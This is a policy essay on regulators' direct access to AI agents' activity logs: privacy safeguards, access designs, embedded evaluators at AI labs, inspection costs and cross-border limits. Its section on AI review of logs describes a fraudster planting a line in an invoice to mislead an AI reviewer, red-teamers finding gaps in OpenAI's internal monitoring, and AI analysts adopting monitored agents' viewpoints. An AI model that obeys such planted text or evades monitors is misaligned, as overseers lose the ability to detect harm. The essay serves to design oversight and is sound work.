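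The allegation, if true, is a good argument for direct access, because the publishers spent two years depending on OpenAI's description of its own systems. Even if it is false, the publishers had no easy way to check. A regulator that relies on a firm to run searches on its behalf has the same problem.

The dispute is less useful as a legal precedent for regulators. The publishers were private parties in a lawsuit, so the constitutional limits on government searches did not decide the outcome. The 20 million chats also came from consumer accounts, and OpenAI says the demand did not affect its business customers or companies that connect their own software to its models. Many companies run their agents through that kind of connection.

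### Contracts that leave nothing to inspect

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the developer stores neither the request nor the answer. The developer may still know how much text the customer sent, for billing. If the café chain had such an agreement, a regulator with full access to the developer's logs would learn nothing about the fake invoice.

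A zero-retention agreement binds only the developer. A hospital, for example, could use one to stop patients' data from accumulating at an outside company while keeping its own log. Regulators have no log to inspect when the deployer also keeps none, or when it rents the agent from a service company that has promised not to keep one.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero-retention agreements. They suggest that developers offer these agreements only to carefully selected customers, to reduce the risk of misuse. This would do little about accidents, since a trustworthy bank's agent can still pay the wrong account. A more direct remedy would be to let the developer retain nothing only if the deployer keeps a log. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements already make an exception for storage that the law requires, so a legislature could add this condition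 without banning the agreements.

Encryption could have a similar effect on consumer products. OpenAI says it is developing encryption on users' devices that would make their chats unreadable even to OpenAI, along with automated systems to detect serious dangers. A regulator could then get readable logs only from the user, except for anything the automated systems had flagged.

### Trade secrets, lawyers' letters and self-incrimination

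The café chain would not want its suppliers to learn the most it will pay for oat milk. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, this is a reason for the authority to keep the log confidential, but not a general reason for the chain to withhold it. Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, secure the data they obtain, and delete them when they no longer need them. They may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers under the Act. This requirement limits access the most, because a regulator that doesn't yet suspect anything will struggle to show that it needs a particular log.

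Confidentiality becomes harder to protect when several authorities share the data. Freedom-of-information laws usually exempt trade secrets, but an official still has to recognise them, and a supplier's price is easier to miss in the middle of a reasoning trace than in a table.

Legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers, can prevent an authority from reading a document at all. The chain's agent read the lawyer's letter without checking whether it was privileged. Because scaffolding often resends earlier text with each new request, one letter might appear in fifty log entries. Competition investigators at the European Commission have a workable procedure for disputed documents, which they keep in a sealed envelope until the dispute is settled. Applying it to agent logs would first require software to find every copy. Firms could help by not giving the agent access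 to lawyers' emails. EU privilege offers firms limited protection, because in competition cases it does not cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers.

The privilege against self-incrimination is a smaller obstacle. In European competition law, a company must hand over existing documents even if they show that it broke the law, but the Commission can't force it to give answers that amount to a confession. A log already exists, so it is closer to a document than to a forced answer. A demand that the chain explain why its agent broke the law would be more open to challenge. Individuals generally have stronger protection than companies, which could matter when a person runs an agent at home.

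### Redaction and pseudonyms

Redaction removes names, account numbers and other identifying details before a regulator sees the log. It works well for passwords, which investigators rarely need, but less well for hiding who people are, because software misses some details and the remaining text can still identify someone. If one chat in ten contained a name and the software missed 1% of those names, 20,000 chats in a sample of 20 million would still contain a name.

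Redaction can also remove the evidence. If the chain's log shows only "[account number]" twice, an investigator can't tell that the number on the invoice differed from the one on file. Redacted inputs are also useless for a faithful replay, since the agent might respond differently to the altered text. OpenAI's first attempt at the 20 million chats shows that a firm can, intentionally or not, satisfy a demand for records with records that hardly anyone can use.

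Pseudonyms solve part of this problem by replacing each name or number with a code that stays the same throughout. The investigator can then see that two account numbers differ, or that two hundred companies paid the same one, without knowing who owns the accounts. The codes must depend on a secret key, because with an ordinary hash an intruder could hash every possible phone number and look for matches.

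Research on re-identification shows how little a pseudonym may hide:

- In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at the New York Times had identified a woman in Georgia from hers.
- Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong.
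- De Montjoye and colleagues (2015) examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people. Knowing the place and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them.
- Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models guess the location, income, sex and other traits of Reddit users from their comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and common anonymisation tools gave little protection.

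To put a name to a record that has been singled out, an intruder must also know a few facts about the person. Such facts are easy to find when an agent shops and books travel. Ezell and colleagues propose that firms store anonymised user identifiers with timestamps and location data, the same combination that identified the card users. Language models have also become much more capable since 2023, so a regulator should assume that anyone who obtains a large pseudonymised log can identify many of the people in it.

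### Counts instead of transcripts

A regulator might be able to notice a widespread fraud without reading any logs, by asking how many companies' agents had paid a certain account and receiving only the total. But totals can still reveal what a single company did. If the answer is 200 for all companies and 199 for all except the café chain, the regulator knows that the chain paid.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that, for any possible answer,

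P(answer with the chain's data) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without the chain's data)

A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise. With ε = 0.5 and the standard noise for counts, the reported total is within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time, so a fraud that hit 200 companies would be obvious. Including the chain's data would make any given answer at most 1.65 times as likely, so the regulator would learn very little about the chain.

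The protection weakens with each question. After ten such questions the guaranteed limit rises from 1.65 to about 148, so somebody has to ration them. The method can't find a single bad payment, because it is designed to hide any one company's data. A regulator could use it to decide where to look, but would then need actual records to explain what happened. If someone has to classify free text before counting it, classification errors will also affect the total.

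### Sealed logs and records of searches

Sealed storage, like the Norwegian tape in its envelope, keeps the complete log but stops anyone from browsing it. The firm could encrypt the log each night and divide the key between a court and an independent body, so that neither could open it alone. After an incident, the regulator would ask the court to unseal the relevant hours. The full inputs would still be available for a replay.

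The regulator could not search sealed logs to discover a fraud, so it would first need another reason for suspicion, such as a complaint from a supplier. Opening the logs would also take too long to stop a system like Knight Capital's. Sealing would not satisfy *Digital Rights Ireland* either, because the Court objected to the storage as well as the access. A legislature would still have to limit which agents' logs are stored and for how long. If either holder lost its part of the key, the logs would be permanently unreadable.

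A regulator that can search logs directly should record who searched, when, for what and why. This adds little work for investigators beyond writing down a reason. An outside auditor can use the record to find improper searches, though it does not prevent them. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches by the FBI of a foreign-intelligence database, including searches for protesters and political donors. Reviews of the FBI's search records helped reveal such misuse, but only after agents had read people's data.

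The record of a regulator's searches is also sensitive. If a fraudster's bank could see that the regulator had searched for his account, somebody there might warn him. The auditor should therefore see the searches promptly, but the people and firms concerned should be told only once this can no longer damage the investigation.

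## How could direct access be built, and could regulators use it?

To use a legal right to read agents' logs, a regulator needs a practical way to reach them and people who can interpret them. The firm can keep the logs and give the regulator a search interface, an independent custodian can hold copies, the firm can send a continuous feed of selected events, or inspectors can work inside the firm. Financial supervisors have tried all four, with mixed results.

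### Searching at the firm

Every German bank has to keep a file of its customers' accounts that the financial regulator, BaFin, can query automatically. The file contains account numbers, holders' names and opening dates, but no balances or payments. Banks must build the system so that they cannot see the queries, which stops them from warning a customer.

A similar interface for agents would let a regulator query the café chain's server to check whether any agent had paid a particular account. The server would return only the matching entries. If two hundred firms recorded payments in the same format, the regulator could query all of them within minutes.

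The firm would still run the software that answers the regulator's queries, so it could program its server to return nothing about a payment it wanted to hide. The regulator would therefore have to check some answers against bank records. Hiding the queries from the firm also carries a risk, because the firm wouldn't notice an intruder using an official's stolen password. A daily limit on queries would reduce the damage.

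### Records with a custodian

Since 2014, firms in the EU that trade derivatives, such as futures, have had to report their contracts to trade repositories. These are private companies, which ESMA supervises, that store the reports and give regulators access to them.

A custodian's copy of an agent's log would survive if the firm went bankrupt or tried to rewrite its own version. The regulator could also search many firms' records at once without relying on each firm's server.

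But relying on a custodian can delay regulators' access. In 2014, the delay at one large repository, run by DTCC, grew from two days to 62 and affected 2.6 billion reports. ESMA fined the company €64,000. If a regulator had to wait 62 days for an agent's log, a developer that keeps logs for only 30 days would already have deleted its own copy.

The custodian would also hold competing firms' emails, prices and passwords in one place. It could store them encrypted, with the key held elsewhere, but then it could not search them.

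### A feed of events, and identifiers for agents

A feed has to leave out nearly everything in the logs. It might include payments to new recipients, changes to an agent's permissions, tool calls that a spending limit blocked, and emergency stops. Regulators could use such a feed to quickly spot that many agents had started paying the same account, but it would miss any kind of harm that its designers had not anticipated.

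To connect events at different firms, the regulator needs to know which agent did what. Chan proposes agent identifiers, which show a person or program that they are dealing with an agent. When an agent makes a payment, the company that runs it could send the bank a unique number for that agent. The identifier could also show whether the agent meets a security standard, among other things. If the café chain's sub-agents had separate identifiers, the bank's records would show which of them paid the invoice, even if both used the same key to the account. Regulators could also count identifiers to measure how much agents do in each industry.

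Chan also proposes activity logs, partly because people may recognise harmful behaviour only long after it happened. An investigator could use the identifier to get from the bank's record to the right log, which would help to explain the payment. But identifiers could restrict competition. If banks and shops dealt only with agents from approved companies, users might be stuck with agents that don't serve them well.

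### Inspectors inside a bank

In 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on derivatives. Around 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff of another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), were assigned to the bank at the time. The New York Times reported that none of them had been placed in the investment office. A Senate inquiry found that the OCC had not noticed when some of the investment office's regular reports stopped arriving.

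Inspectors can question staff, follow a lead from one system to another and ask for a log before anyone deletes it. No other design offers this, but the JPMorgan case shows that even more than a hundred inspectors can examine the wrong areas.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, according to Perez, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement.

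In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

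METR published an approach to such assessments that same month, in which it reserves the right to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether METR's findings depend significantly on what was removed. METR soon used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. For this report, it could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

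Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under older and much tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that evaluators who see more secrets can publish a smaller share of their evidence. This would be less of a problem for a public regulator, which can act on evidence it has to keep confidential.

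OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

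Gyges objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed legally requiring large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Under the proposal, a separate system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

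Even an independent evaluator may not know what to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

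Whether an agent paid a certain invoice is a much easier question, but embedded evaluators are poorly placed to answer it. They work at the developers and mainly study models, training and how those companies use AI internally. The café chain's spending limits and approval screens are on the chain's computers.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Speed | Completeness | Privacy | Security | Cost |
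|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search at the firm | Minutes per query | Whatever the firm logged, if its server answers honestly | Only matching entries leave the firm | No central store, but a stolen official login could reach every firm | Every firm builds and maintains an interface |
| Custodian | Depends on how often firms send copies | Whatever firms sent, even if they later fail | Full logs leave the firm | One very attractive target | Storage and protection for everyone's logs |
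| Feed | Seconds to a day | Only the events in the specification | Little free text leaves the firm | A central store, but with less in it | Every firm has to reprogram when the specification changes |
| Inspectors | Immediate, but at one firm at a time | Logs, systems and staff, as far as inspectors look | Inspectors may read anything they open | No new store, but more people with inside access | Salaries; realistic only at large firms |

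A regulator could combine feeds, searches and inspectors. A feed might show that hundreds of agents were paying one account, and the regulator could then search records at a few of the firms running those agents to find the invoice and the instructions behind a payment. Inspectors would make sense at a handful of developers and very large deployers.

### A hundred thousand hours of reading

Suppose a large deployer runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and each leaves a log of 200,000 tokens. That makes 2 billion tokens a day, or about 1.5 billion words:

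1,500,000,000 words ÷ 250 words per minute = 6,000,000 minutes = 100,000 hours

A single session takes ten hours to read, so six inspectors reading eight hours a day and doing nothing else would get through about five sessions a day. To keep up with this one firm, the regulator would need 12,500 people reading for the same hours.

Reading a random sample doesn't help much if harm is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, so the firm has about one a day. The chance that a random sample of n sessions includes at least one harmful session is:

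1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

A 95% chance requires an n of about 30,000, which is three days of the firm's entire output and would take 300,000 hours to read. The reader also has to recognise the harm, which is difficult when a payment on a convincing fake invoice looks much like any other payment.

Random samples are more useful for common problems. If inspectors read 300 random sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 100 is harmful. Reading them takes 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. The same 300 sessions would be enough for a firm a thousand times as large.

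Inspectors can read far less if they know where to look. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 daily sessions include a payment to a new account, and that these sessions account for half of the harmful ones. One in 400 of the payment sessions is then harmful, so inspectors would need to sample about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of including a harmful one. If they read only the part around each payment, at 15 minutes per session, the work falls from 300,000 hours to 300. They would still miss the other half of the harmful sessions, which include no such payment.

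### Letting AI read the logs

An AI model could read all 2 billion tokens for $2,000 a day, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. That is far less than the salaries of 12,500 people. Deciding what to do with the resulting alerts would be harder.

Suppose the model flags 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 101 alerts, of which roughly one is real. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 25 hours, so three or four people could do it. But because more than 99% of the alerts would be false, the reviewers could easily start dismissing them too quickly.

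This model would also miss one harmful session every ten days, among about 99,000 that it did not flag. Inspectors would have to read almost 300,000 unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of reading a harmful one, so they can't find out how good the model is just by reading those sessions.

A better test is to plant sessions known to be harmful. If the model catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for that kind of session is probably between 83% and 94%. People who try to defeat a monitor may find worse gaps. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

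Logs also contain text written by outsiders, who can use it to manipulate a model that reads them. A fraudster could add a line to a fake invoice telling any AI reviewer that a manager had already verified the account. Even without such tricks, the AI analysts at OpenAI tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read. A regulator could reduce these risks by using two models from different developers, neither of which made the agent under review, and by having people read the original passage before acting on an alert.

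The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns that leading developers already use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A regulator that relied on AI review would have the same difficulty.

### Do regulators have the people?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise around 60,000 more for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). To help its staff handle this workload, the FCA plans to use generative AI to sort information from firms and speed up authorisations. In June its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it was also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, which draws on a billion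 rows of data a day.

The European Central Bank's supervisors also have a program, Athena, that searches and classifies documents about banks. Such tools show that regulators can handle large volumes of data, at least when the data suit the software. The Consolidated Audit Trail took in about 600 billion records per trading day in 2024. Software can check stock orders against fixed rules, but most of an agent's log is free text.

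Regulators may find experts harder to get than computing power. The European AI Office's 40 safety staff are responsible for far more than logs. Regulators also have to compete with better-funded private evaluators for the same specialists. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

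Regulators with too few staff could at least limit collection to what they can use. Chan warns that information alone doesn't reduce risk, and that delays in acting on it could be harmful because AI is developing quickly. A regulator might start with records of payments and a few other risky actions, and add others once it has staff to follow up on them.

### Would firms log less?

Firms that expect a regulator to read their logs have a reason to keep fewer of them. Wall Street banks, for example, must keep business messages, but many employees discussed business on WhatsApp and other private channels that nobody archived. Since 2021, American regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties for these record-keeping failures.

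A legal minimum for logging would help, particularly if missing logs counted against the firm, as missing accounts do in German tax law. Agents are easier to record than bankers in one respect, because an agent can't pay anyone without a tool call, and the bank will have its own record of the payment. Conversations among the people in charge are harder to capture. If a manager decided by phone to loosen the agent's payment checks, the log would show the new setting but not the reason.

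### Would regulators share the blame?

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud suggests that shared blame would be more a political problem than a legal one. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him over 16 years. In 2006 its investigators asked for his account number at the depository that holds American shares, but nobody called the depository. Madoff later said he had expected them to call and discover that the trades did not exist.

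Victims who sued the SEC lost, because American law largely protects agencies from liability for how they use their discretion, but the agency's reputation suffered severely. A law on direct access could state that the deployer remains responsible for its agent whatever the regulator could have seen. It should also require the regulator to record which alerts it received and why it dismissed them. Otherwise the regulator might prefer not to look, since missing a warning is easier to defend than ignoring one.

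### What happens when someone breaks in?

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and took earnings results that companies had not yet published. The SEC later sued, alleging that traders used these results before at least 157 announcements and made more than $4 million. The agency had detected and fixed the flaw the hackers used in 2016, but did not learn until August 2017 that the intruders might have traded on what they took. Some of the stolen documents were test filings, which companies had submitted only to check that the system would accept them.

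A regulator can also lose access because of a breach. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' emails for more than a year. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back on the information they shared electronically with the OCC.

Attackers also target outside evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, others searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

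These cases favour leaving full logs at the firms, because an intruder who breaks into one firm then gets only that firm's logs instead of everyone's. A small firm does not necessarily protect its logs better than a regulator would. A café chain, for example, probably has no security team.

### What would it cost a café?

The logs are cheap to store. If the café chain's agent ran ten sessions a day at 200,000 tokens each, a year of logs would be about three gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. The expensive parts are building a search interface, keeping it secure and having someone answer the regulator's questions.

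Most small deployers rent their agents, so the law could require the provider to build one interface for regulators that covers all its customers. These deployers would probably pay a little more in rent. Chan suggests limiting such measures to high-stakes areas, such as finance and law. An agent that can only draft menus could then be exempt, but one that can move money would be covered even at a small firm. The exemption should depend on what the agent can do as well as on the firm's size, because a fraudster can steal from two hundred small firms as easily as from one large one.

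### Logs in another country

Suppose the café chain is in Munich, the company that runs its agent is in California, and the logs are on a server in Singapore. A German regulator can order the chain to produce whatever it can download. But the regulator generally can't send inspectors to California or Singapore without permission, and local laws may restrict what the company hands over.

Laws on criminal evidence have begun to address access to data held abroad. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires certain communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control if they receive a valid order, wherever the data are stored. But the GDPR recognises a foreign authority's order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, although other legal grounds may allow the transfer. Since August 2026 a court or prosecutor in one EU country has been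 able to order many online service providers in another to produce electronic evidence, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These orders are available only in criminal cases, so regulators can't use them for routine inspections.

A country can instead make access a condition of doing business there. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their payment data in India so that it would have "unfettered supervisory access". In 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for almost a year because the company had not complied. The method works, but if every country used it, a company might need a separate data store in each, and governments that spy on their citizens would have easier access to the data.

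The United States made access to its stock markets conditional on inspection of audit files, without requiring that the files be stored locally. For years China had prevented American inspectors from reading the files of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. The two sides reached an agreement in 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks examining files in Hong Kong.

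The AI Act takes a milder approach, requiring non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU who handles authorities' requests for logs. If the provider refuses to send the logs, the representative can't produce them, and the regulator may then have to restrict the product's sale. None of this is likely to work quickly enough to save a log that will be deleted in 30 days, so an agreement to preserve records while governments argue about access would be particularly valuable.

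### Agents that nobody else hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on it at home. No developer sees the requests, no service company keeps a log, and the user can switch off any logging in the scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A serious fraudster may therefore lose little capability by avoiding hosted agents.

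Chan suggests working through the companies that these agents still depend on. Cloud hosts could investigate unusually large uses of computing power, although this would miss an agent on a home computer. A bank could require a digital signature that identifies each agent, but a fraudster's agent can log in with a person's password and pretend to be that person. The requirement would therefore stop honest agents without a signature more reliably than dishonest ones.

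So direct access to logs would rarely reveal a criminal's own agent, but it could still expose the crime through the logs of victims' agents. Whoever sent the fake invoice may have used an agent that kept no records, but the email, the account number and the payment would be in the café chain's log.
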